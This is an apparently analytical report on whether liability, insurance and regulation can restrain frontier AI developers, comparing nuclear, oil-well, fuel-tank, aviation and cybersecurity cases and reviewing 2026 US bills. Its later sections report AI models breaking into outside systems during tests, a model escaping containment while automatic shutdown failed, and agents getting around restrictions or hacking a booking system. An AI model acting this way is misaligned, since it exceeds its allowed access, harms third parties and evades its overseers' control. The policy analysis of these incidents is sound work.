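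In 1975, Congress replaced most of the government's promise to pay for nuclear accidents with an industry pool. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that total, and Congress has promised only to consider what else to do. The Japanese government has put the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion.

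Supporters of the American system for nuclear power consider it a success, arguing that licences keep the plants safe, the insurance pool pays the victims, and the liability cap allows a useful industry to exist. No member of the public is known to have died from radiation released by an American commercial reactor. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 released little radiation, and insurers paid claims of about $71 million. Victims don't have to prove who was at fault in a serious accident, and the operator's insurance pays even if a supplier made the mistake. Trout argues that concentrating liability on one company makes insurance work better, because a single insurer then has a clear reason to monitor that company.

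Critics see the same history as evidence that the Price-Anderson Act subsidized nuclear power. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted a finding that one company would probably not have completed its reactors without the Act. If investors would build a plant only when someone else bore the cost of the worst accidents, they may have judged those accidents too likely or too expensive to bear themselves. Weil's objection that the liability cap weakens the incentive to prevent the worst disasters is consistent with this view.

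The safety record of American reactors is too short to settle the matter. They have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without a disaster costing more than the cap. If the chance of such a disaster were one in 5,000 per reactor-year, there would still be a 45 per cent chance of seeing none in 4,000 reactor-years. At one in 50,000, that chance would be 92 per cent. The record therefore favours the lower risk by only about two to one.

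The rules are more informative than the record. An operator with one reactor owes the same $158 million to the pool whether it caused the accident or a company a thousand miles away did. Liability therefore gives it only a modest reason to run its own plant carefully, but a surprisingly strong reason to worry about everyone else's. Operators already had much more to lose from an accident than their liability payment. The accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor that had been in commercial service for about three months, and the clean-up cost around $1 billion. The threat of such a loss, the risk of losing a licence and the operators' inspections of one another after 1979 probably explain most of the care they took.

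Nuclear operators could share safety lessons with little risk of losing business because they barely competed. Most were utilities that sold power in their own territories at prices set by state regulators, so none could take another's customers by finishing a reactor first. Friedman's proposal to make AI developers pay each other's debts would use the same mechanism among companies that are competing with one another.

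### Why liability and insurance did little for cybersecurity

Most of the known accidents with frontier models so far have been computer break-ins, which the law has long dealt with. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy researcher Josephine Wolff argue that lawsuits and insurance have done little to make companies protect their systems, and that people who hope to use liability and insurance to make AI safe should expect similar results.

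Someone whose bank details turn up in a fraud can rarely prove which of many hacked companies lost them. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, people whose data might be misused, but hasn't been yet, have often been unable to sue for damages in federal court. Software makers disclaim most responsibility in their licence terms, so a business hacked through a faulty program usually cannot recover its losses from the maker. In the earlier formula, then, the harm is large but the chance of having to pay for it is tiny.

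Cyber insurers had more trouble predicting losses than insurers of fuel tanks, which rust at a predictable rate. Hackers change their methods once a defence works, so last year's claims are a poor guide to next year's. An insurer that demanded expensive precautions also risked losing the customer to a competitor that asked only for a completed questionnaire. Trout noted that the lawyers whom insurers hire after an attack sometimes keep the lessons secret.

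Others read the record more favourably. Tech Policy Press credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity after the password, a standard precaution. In a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff published by LawAI, an employee of an AI insurance company leaves open whether insurers will spread good practices or merely protect their customers with legal manoeuvres. The favourable and unfavourable readings could both be right, because an insurer can easily check whether a company uses a second proof of identity but not whether its engineers write secure software, which is closer to what an AI insurer would need to know. Neither side has a comparison group like the Illinois petrol stations, so the evidence here is weaker than the evidence on tanks and wells.

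### How close these cases come to frontier AI

| Industry | Size of harm | Could the companies pay? | Rivalry | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas oil and gas | Tens of thousands of dollars or more per abandoned well | Large ones yes, small ones often not | Many sellers, no prize for being first | After bonds, about two-thirds fewer abandoned wells per lease and 51 to 69 per cent fewer blowouts |
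| Factories after *Bestfoods* | $43 million on average to clean up a serious site | Parents usually, subsidiaries often not | Ordinary competition | 5 to 9 per cent more toxic waste on land when parents' liability shrank |
| Underground fuel tanks | About $125,000 per leak | Small owners often not | Local competition | Over 20 per cent fewer leaks with insurance priced by risk |
| Listed companies that broke environmental laws | About $13 million in fines and damages, and $94 million in clean-up and compliance | Mostly yes | Varied | Market losses close to legal penalties, with no clear loss of reputation |
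| Boeing 737 MAX | 346 deaths and more than $18 billion in costs to Boeing | Yes | One close rival | None measured |
| Nuclear power | Up to $100 billion or more | Only up to the cap | Very weak | None measured |
| Cybersecurity | From trivial losses to billions of dollars | Varied | Strong among software makers | Little, in Schwarcz and Wolff's view, but nobody has measured it cleanly |

In the table, researchers have measured the effect of liability or insurance only where accidents are small, frequent and well understood, and where no company makes a fortune by moving first. Unfortunately, where the harm is enormous or a company has a close rival, the only evidence is historical and has to be interpreted.

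The companies that own wells and fuel tanks are most like those at the lower end of the AI industry. A start-up that sells AI agents to small firms and could not pay for a few million dollars of damage is much like a Texas producer with six wells. The results suggest that requiring a bond or insurance would make such companies noticeably more careful and would drive some of the worst out of business. The results are poor evidence about Alphabet or Microsoft, because the large Texas producers hardly reacted to the bond, since they could already pay for damage.

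*Bestfoods* matters even for the leading developers, because a rich technology company could move its riskiest research into a subsidiary with few assets. If that research caused harm, a court would have to decide whether the parent should pay. Shareholders already have limited liability, so Alphabet and Amazon wouldn't owe Anthropic's debts even though both own stakes in it. A rich developer could also leave the riskiest uses of its models to small customers, much as large oil companies can sell their old wells.

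Of these cases, Boeing is the most like a frontier AI developer. It was solvent and well known, it was losing customers to a rival, and its regulator didn't fully understand its product. Boeing had the advantage that its planes could be grounded after a crash, whereas a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Nuclear power is closest in the size of the possible harm, but its operators were not racing each other. In cybersecurity, as with AI, it is hard to trace harm to whoever caused it, and for AI-assisted hacking the problem is identical.

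## What current law and bills would make developers pay or prove

Texas made small oil producers more careful by requiring every producer to post a bond. American lawmakers have enacted few of the many measures they have proposed to make frontier developers more careful. As of early December 2026, Congress did not appear to have passed any of the federal bills below, and any still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. For now, developers are covered by ordinary injury law, some state disclosure laws and a voluntary accord with the White House.

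### Duties to pay

Anyone injured by an AI model can already sue its developer for negligence. At least one court has also let a product liability claim go ahead, in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about a chatbot, though the plaintiff still had to prove the claim, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive business practices could hold developers accountable. He also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

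Victims can already sue, so the bills that create duties to pay mostly change q, the chance in the earlier formula that a developer has to pay. Suppose a bill raised q from 30 to 50 per cent. In the invented $20 billion cyberattack, liability would then add $10 billion to the developer's loss instead of $6 billion. In the trillion-dollar disaster, it would add $15 billion instead of $9 billion, which is still under 6 per cent of what the developer would lose without liability.

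The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025 by senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would classify AI systems as products. Federal and state attorneys general and private people could sue over a defective design or a failure to warn, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act*. In the committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Durbin argues that letting victims sue would force companies to design for safety, and Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car, whose maker parents can sue. Some supporters also cite Section 230, the law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, as a mistake to avoid repeating. The announcement also promises that safety would no longer come second to releasing products quickly, but liability probably can't do much to achieve that when developers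 are racing each other.

Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that, under one less prominent provision, a business that used a developer's model may have to pay in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach. A hospital thinking of buying from a startup worth $1 billion would then have reason to ask whether the startup could pay for an accident. But the hospital might have to pay for a defect it had no way of finding, and its right to recover the money from a bankrupt developer would be worth little.

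The other provision, the effective date, would apply the act to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. A developer releasing a model today therefore has some reason to plan for the bill even though it hasn't passed. If the developer thinks the bill has a one in five chance of passing, and the bill would raise q from 30 to 50 per cent, it should already be using 34 per cent for q.

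The libertarian magazine Reason objects that the bill's definition of harm includes emotional distress and some kinds of distorted behaviour. Its article *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* argues that companies would spend time and money making their products excessively safe instead of keeping America ahead. The objection about emotional distress is more serious for chatbots, where almost any conversation might upset someone, than for an AI agent that breaks into a bank.

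Hawley's newer proposal, with the Democrat Chris Murphy, concerns hacking. Hawley announced it on 29 September 2026 and argued for it the next day at the hearing where Ohm spoke. It would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both. On 1 October, Roll Call described the bill as upcoming, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that the senators had introduced it.

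Hawley's examples were an AI agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room and one that shuts down a bank. Most developers could pay for accidents like these, and the victims may not be their customers, so liability has a good chance of making developers more careful. But recklessness is a demanding standard, because it usually means ignoring a serious risk one knew about, while negligence requires only carelessness. A hospital that can already sue for negligence in a state court would gain little from a federal claim that is harder to prove. The standard also favours a developer that never tested its model for hacking over one that tested it, found the danger and released it anyway. Ramakrishnan has the same worry about liability in general.

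Criminal penalties have the advantage that a company can't pass a prison sentence on to its insurer. But Ohm warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, which lawmakers wrote with human defendants in mind. Prosecutors could use these laws against someone who sends an AI agent to rob a bank, but they would struggle when a model escapes from a test and nobody at the developer intended it to attack anyone.

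The CLAIM Act, a House draft that the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released in October 2026, more directly addresses the gap in what developers already stand to lose. It would make it easier for third parties to sue when AI agents cause harm, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Third parties include strangers like the blacked-out hospital.

#### The argument over strict liability

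Hawley and Murphy's bill would require proof of recklessness, while Ohm wanted Congress to impose liability regardless of fault. Kahn objects that Ohm's approach might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets.

The open-source objection to strict liability is probably right about rich companies. A developer that lets anyone download its model would be liable for harm it can't control. Whether that is a flaw depends on how much harm the downloads do. If they do a lot, making the developer pay is the purpose of the rule. Small developers with few assets would have much less to lose, so the rule could discourage Meta from releasing models openly while barely affecting a startup that does the same.

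The worry that developers will enter their customers' markets makes sense if a developer is liable for harm no matter how a customer uses its model. A company that sold its model to a thousand law firms would be responsible for how each firm used it, though it couldn't supervise them, and might prefer to sell legal advice itself. That could make the advice safer, but it would leave fewer independent businesses using AI, and the developers are already very large.

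Other politicians want to limit liability. A bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, would protect developers from some lawsuits when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. In return, PYMNTS reports, a developer would have to publish a description of its model and the key design specifications. This resembles Ball's bargain but requires much less of the developer, because publishing a document is cheaper than passing an audit.

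None of these bills includes near-miss damages, compulsory insurance or shared liability among rivals, according to descriptions by their sponsors and the press. The bills would make ordinary damages easier to win, which helps most with accidents whose damages the developer can afford to pay.

### Duties to prove safety or obey an order

Hawley also sponsors a bill that would impose requirements on developers before an accident happens. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of advanced models would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and would be fined $1 million a day if they deployed a model without complying. Blumenthal accused AI companies of rushing unsafe products to market, often without basic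 testing, in remarks quoted in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. He was still urging colleagues to support the bill a year later.

It is not clear that the bill amounts to a licensing requirement. Reason says developers would need the department's approval before deployment, and quotes Dean Ball calling the bill a "federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Sen. Josh Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), mentions only that developers must submit information before they deploy. A developer racing its competitors could prepare a submission while it finished the model and lose no time, but waiting for approval might delay it by months.

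A more powerful group of senators has been negotiating a bill that would clearly include a veto. Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar want developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court, according to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*.

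The senators call this a "duty of care", a term also used in negligence law. In a negligence case, the victim has to show afterwards that the company was careless. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the proposal would instead let the commerce secretary demand proof in advance that a developer was taking reasonable steps. The reported terms include no new right for victims to sue.

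*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and that nobody had published the bill's text by mid-September. The talks had stalled by the end of that month. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

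The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down a dangerous model that is already running, or to limit its use. Reps. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to carry out such orders, according to Lieu's office in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The bill covers companies with $500 million in revenue or models that used $100 million of computing power, according to Katie Couric Media's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI "Kill Switch" Bill After OpenAI Security Scare*, so it would reach a startup with costly models and few sales. That is useful because such a startup has too little money for lawsuits to deter it much.

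A shutdown order comes too late if the harm happens in minutes or if people have already downloaded the model, but the prospect of one could still make developers careful. In the invented race, a three-month shutdown would cost the developer about $60 billion if each lost month is worth $20 billion. Hurrying gains the developer a month's lead worth $17.3 billion after allowing for the added risk of disaster, so the developer would still hurry unless that raised the chance of a shutdown order by nearly 30 percentage points.

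Anthropic has been showing lawmakers its own draft. It would let the government block a release only if the model could cause at least $1 billion of damage, or kill or seriously injure about 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or evasion of its developer's control. Independent evaluators would inspect the developer and report such dangers to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing. The department would take the evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to block the release. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) criticizes the draft for treating $999 million of damage and 49 deaths as no real problem.

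That complaint is unfair if victims can still sue over smaller accidents. The threshold would leave the corrupted records to the courts and the $20 billion cyberattack to the government, roughly as Shavell's four tests suggest. The burden of proof is a bigger weakness, because the government, unlike a licensing authority, would have to show that the model is dangerous. A racing developer would gain from every week the case took unless the judge put the release on hold. Developers could also pay their own evaluators, provided the evaluators stayed independent. No other federal agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, which would rule out the powers in the Kill Switch Act.

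Most of these proposals control the release of a model, so a developer could keep training its next model while officials debated the last one. At the September hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, asked senators to require evaluations during development and internal use as well. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill goes much further and would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. According to TechSpot, developers who ignored the rules could go to prison for 20 years. Of these proposals, only the Sanders bill would remove the reward for moving first, and it had not become law by December.

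Few lawmakers treat liability and approval as alternatives. Hawley has a bill of each kind, and Trahan co-sponsors both a House bill on audits and the CLAIM Act. Representative Ro Khanna's plan combines certification of new models with liability, criminal penalties and a new federal agency, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). The main objection at the September hearing came from Republicans such as Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, who feared that restraint would let China win. This concern about a race between countries applies much more to a slow approval process than to damages paid after an accident.

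### The fines compared with a month's lead

In the invented race, the developer gains $20 billion by moving a month early. The table is based on the developer breaking each rule for 30 days to do so.

| Rule | Largest penalty | Cost of a 30-day violation | Share of the $20 billion gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| State frontier laws | $1 million to $3 million | At most $3 million | 0.015% |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | $1 million a day | $30 million | 0.15% |
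| AI Kill Switch Act, if the fine is per violation | $20 million | $20 million | 0.1% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, if the fine is per day | $20 million a day | $600 million | 3% |

The Kill Switch Act appears twice because the reports differ on its maximum fine. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* puts it at $20 million per violation, while Katie Couric Media puts it at $20 million per day.

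Moving early also adds $2.7 billion to the developer's expected loss from a disaster, so a fine would have to cost it another $17.3 billion to make it wait. That is about $580 million a day, some 29 times the largest fine in the table. The $300 billion developer could not pay full damages for a trillion-dollar disaster, but it could pay this fine, so Congress could make the fine large enough to work just by raising the amount.

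In this example, even the small fines would cost a developer that hurries more than ordinary liability. Liability adds about $90 million to the average cost of hurrying, while a $20 million daily fine would total $600 million, whether or not anything went wrong.

Developers also have reasons other than the fine to obey a rule. A court can order a company to stop, and executives who defied the order would risk punishment for contempt. The power to block a model is therefore a much stronger deterrent than the penalties alone, because a blocked developer loses the $20 billion month itself. Boeing suffered this kind of loss when regulators grounded the 737 MAX. A requirement to submit paperwork doesn't block a model, so a developer might reasonably treat a penalty of $1 million a day as a cost of doing business.

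### Duties to disclose

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. The laws also protect whistleblowers and cap penalties at between $1 million and $3 million, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. In California and New York, the state attorney general enforces the law, and injured members of the public cannot sue over a violation.

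These laws can still affect lawsuits. California penalises a developer that doesn't follow its own published safety plan, and a victim suing for negligence could use the plan to show what the developer thought reasonable care required. But the developer writes the plan, so it has a reason to promise little. A small firm might also learn from an incident report whose AI agent corrupted its records. If disclosure raised the chance of paying for the $100 million accident from 5 to 30 per cent, it would add $25 million to the developer's expected loss, more than eight times the largest state fine.

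Congress has considered replacing the state laws with a national one. The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, would require frontier developers to disclose information and pass a form of third-party audit. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). IAPP reports that the draft allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, far above the state caps. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan co-sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements as risk-management plans, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers.

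A single national rule could weaken deterrence if it also displaced state tort law. The Senate draft would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, such as helping someone design a biological weapon. If that clause covered only disclosure laws, a developer would escape fines of a few million dollars. If courts read it to cover negligence lawsuits too, the developer would also escape the $6 billion that liability adds in the hypothetical cyberattack. The clause's wording may matter more to a developer than anything else in the bill except the power to block a release. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a different approach in the Trump America AI Act, a March 2026 draft that would override some state AI rules but let states pass stronger protections.

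The White House has also required some disclosure without a new statute. In October 2026, after another incident at Anthropic, it ordered frontier developers to disclose any known cases of AI agents acting on their own and to help the affected organisations. Kahn calls this the closest the Trump administration had come to a mandate for AI companies.

### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They promised four layers of safety controls and audits. President Trump called the promise "morally binding", but the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the panel that held the next day's hearing, warned that voluntary commitments could be empty declarations.

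Gan applies the model of three racing developers to the accord. The audits could reduce the danger if they led developers to do more safety work, but they would not slow the race, because each developer would gain as much as before from speeding up.

Breaking the accord might still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, for example by advertising audits they never carried out. A court deciding a negligence case might also treat the promised controls as evidence of what a careful developer does.

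The larger threat is political. Kahn writes that the administration had strongly implied it would restrict the products of companies that ignored its voluntary requests. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* cites Rep. Ted Lieu's office as saying the administration had already clamped down on advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic over security concerns. If the invented developer saw a 10 per cent chance that skipping the audits would lead to a three-month delay, its expected loss would be $6 billion, ten times the largest 30-day fine in the table. That might well be enough to make it carry out the audits.

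## How AI developers have behaved under lawsuits and competition

AI developers have faced lawsuits over chatbots since 2024. In 2026 they also faced investigations, accidents with their own models and public calls to slow down together. Their responses are evidence of how liability affects them, but are hard to interpret because several pressures usually arrived at once. A company that adds a safeguard after a lawsuit may be worried about damages, newspaper coverage, a regulator or losing customers. Dates help to separate these motives, because a lawsuit can't explain a change that came before it unless the company saw the lawsuit coming.

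### Chatbot deaths and the changes that followed

Character.AI, a start-up founded in 2021, lets people talk to chatbots that play celebrities and fictional characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families then sued the company, some claiming that its chatbots had sent their children sexual content or encouraged self-harm. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI.

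| Date | What happened first | What the company then did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | It adds pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources, in the same week |
| December 2024 | More families sue Character.AI | It announces a separate model for teenagers |
| April 2025 | Users and journalists complain that an update makes ChatGPT flatter people | OpenAI withdraws the update within days |
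| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | It launches parental controls on 29 September |
| September 2025 | More families sue Character.AI, and the Federal Trade Commission questions several chatbot companies | It announces on 29 October that under-18s will lose open-ended chats |

CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) describes Character.AI's changes as coming "in the wake of the lawsuits". That is accurate, but it doesn't show that the lawsuits caused the changes, because a death, a lawsuit and press coverage tend to come close together. No similar company got the coverage without the lawsuits, so there is no comparison like the one the Illinois petrol stations provided. When Character.AI announced the ban on under-18 chats, it cited news reports and questions from regulators, but a defendant has good reason not to credit a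 lawsuit, because that might sound like admitting a flaw.

The speed of the changes suggests that the companies were already working on some of them. Designing, testing and launching a feature usually takes more than a few days, so Character.AI had probably prepared its pop-ups before Garcia sued. It may have expected a lawsuit, in which case the threat of liability made it more careful, as economists say it should. Or it may have acted because it knew its users were in trouble.

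Liability is supposed to influence companies even before they are sued, but OpenAI's timing gives that theory less support. OpenAI could follow Garcia's case for ten months before the Raines sued it, and a judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead in May 2025. Yet OpenAI launched parental controls only after the Raines' lawsuit, 34 days later. Garcia's case apparently influenced OpenAI less than being sued itself.

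The flattering update fits Polinsky and Shavell's account of product safety, because millions of users could see the fault and OpenAI fixed it without any lawsuit. Other customers cannot see a teenager's private conversation about suicide, so a harmful one does much less damage to the company's reputation until a family sues.

The pop-ups, age limits and parental controls cost companies money and lost them some users, but did not require them to hold back new models or fall behind competitors. Liability could be expected to produce this kind of care even under heavy competition. It is unknown whether the changes saved anyone. The state lawsuits described below allege that some of OpenAI's safeguards are easy to get around.

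#### What the lawsuits have cost

Character.AI agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, in January 2026. No jury appears to have decided a chatbot death case against Character.AI or OpenAI. A mother sued OpenAI in June 2026 over her daughter's suicide, as CBS News reported in *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents families, announced three more cases against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

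OpenAI could afford to lose all the lawsuits counted in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), which lists a dozen earlier complaints from Tech Justice Law and four new ones. A single coordinated proceeding in California will handle many of them. If each of the 16 plaintiffs won $28 million, the sum that the first jury awarded over the Ethiopian crash of the Boeing 737 MAX, OpenAI would owe $448 million. That is about six days of revenue, based on the $6.7 billion it took in during the second quarter of 2026, according to Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article in a Chinese business daily.

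On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI, using the same lawyers and many identical passages in their complaints. They mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harming people, especially children. They say it rushed out releases with too little testing and never kept a promise to devote more computing power to safety research. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving AI models unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

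A recent case against Meta gives a sense of how large settlements could be. In August Meta agreed to pay states $17 billion over children's safety and to make sweeping changes to Instagram and Facebook, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). That is about seven and a half months of OpenAI's revenue, and close to the $20 billion that the hypothetical developer gains by moving a month early. But Meta paid for years of conduct, so its cost per month of delay avoided was far lower than this comparison suggests.

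#### A defendant that ran out of money

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023. It now reports assets of between $50 million and $100 million, and four verdicts of $28 million each would exceed the top of that range.

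The company had lost much of its value before Garcia sued. In September 2024 its founders and dozens of employees joined Google as part of a $2.7 billion deal, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Garcia sued weeks later and also named Google and the founders as defendants, so she could seek damages from richer parties than the start-up. If a company without a rich partner went bankrupt, a family it had harmed could seek compensation only in bankruptcy court.

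Liability may have helped push Character.AI out of business, much as compulsory bonds pushed out the weakest Texas oil producers. It is hard to say how much, because the company was also losing money and competing with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The platform still exists, and the company hopes to sell it by the end of the year. Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for some of the company's intellectual property. If the platform is sold, the chatbots could continue under a wealthier owner, which would restore some of the deterrence that the bankruptcy removed.

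### The break-ins of 2026

Unlike Character.AI, some companies build models that could attack a hospital or a power grid, and these companies had their own accidents in 2026. In July, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, disclosed between 30 July and 9 September, in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

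These companies have about as much to lose as any AI developer, yet their models all broke into strangers' systems. The risk of losing that much was not enough to prevent this type of accident across the industry. The break-ins don't prove that the companies were too careless, because even a developer that took ideal care would have some accidents, and the known damage was small.

#### What OpenAI did next

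According to Yona's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident* (2026), OpenAI apologised and called the break-in a "new kind of security incident". It froze some research and restarted projects one by one under tighter controls. Then, on 7 August, it told Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required stronger protections before work on such a model could continue normally.

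On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the break-in and the Astra evaluation had led to its new safeguards. It had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned training run. Liu adds that the new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour.

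No court had ordered any of this, and the damages Hugging Face could have claimed were tiny. In the invented race, stopping completely for two weeks would cost a developer about $9 billion. OpenAI's pause was only partial, so it presumably cost less. The episode therefore supports the sceptics on one point, that fear of a worse accident and the company's own policy influenced OpenAI more than the likely damages could have.

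But all of this came after the accident. OpenAI already had tools that could detect what a model was trying to do. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the company had not used them in the test because it underestimated the model, according to Yang's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, another Chinese report. Suppose the test used $5 million of computing power, so that monitoring it would have cost another $1 million. A developer that stood to lose $30 billion from a major cyberattack, as in the earlier example, should pay this if monitoring lowers the chance of an attack by even one in 30,000. Adding $6 billion of expected damages barely changes that threshold, to one in 36,000. A developer that skips the monitoring must think the danger is practically zero, and higher damages won't correct that belief. A rule or an insurer could require monitoring in every test, whatever the developer believes.

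Astra's delay was also short. OpenAI announced the delay on 7 August, and by 11 September Astra had so many users that the company didn't have enough computing power (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI may well have finished the necessary safety work in those five weeks, but outsiders couldn't check. Liu reports that some suspected the delay was a marketing exercise, or feared that "paused for safety" might become an excuse for training runs that had gone badly.

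On 20 September another research model got out of a restricted training environment. The new monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again and abandoned the one involved. Its precautions had clearly improved since July, when OpenAI took nearly a week to notice the break-in, but they were still inadequate.

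#### How the law responded

More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Such a request puts little burden on a company, but it makes a later lawsuit easier to win. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Senator Josh Hawley sent Sam Altman 16 questions due by 1 October and called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless". Hawley's liability bill also uses recklessness as its standard.

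The October state lawsuits cite OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face, so states are already using the company's openness against it. Iowa also brought a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI's existential legal crisis*, expect company lawyers to push for less candour. Ramakrishnan has the same worry about safety testing.

On September 25, with Florida already suing and the Senate investigating, OpenAI published several more accounts of its agents misbehaving. It was slower in another case, in which an agent got around restrictions on an Australian government statistics portal in June and the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that patient records were exposed. Since October the White House has required developers to disclose such cases, so future disclosures will be weaker evidence of what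 developers would do voluntarily.

Small incidents may never reach a court. Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. That person has no damages worth suing for, but a developer could learn a lot from the incident, because the same behaviour in a hospital's booking system could hurt people.

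### Slowing down alone or together

OpenAI unilaterally paused training in August, which seems to contradict the claim that race pressure makes caution impossible. But the pause was brief, and Altman said it would delay later releases, not the next one. Liu reports that investors were disappointed at the time with OpenAI's growth compared with that of Anthropic, which had revenue of more than $11.5 billion for the quarter.

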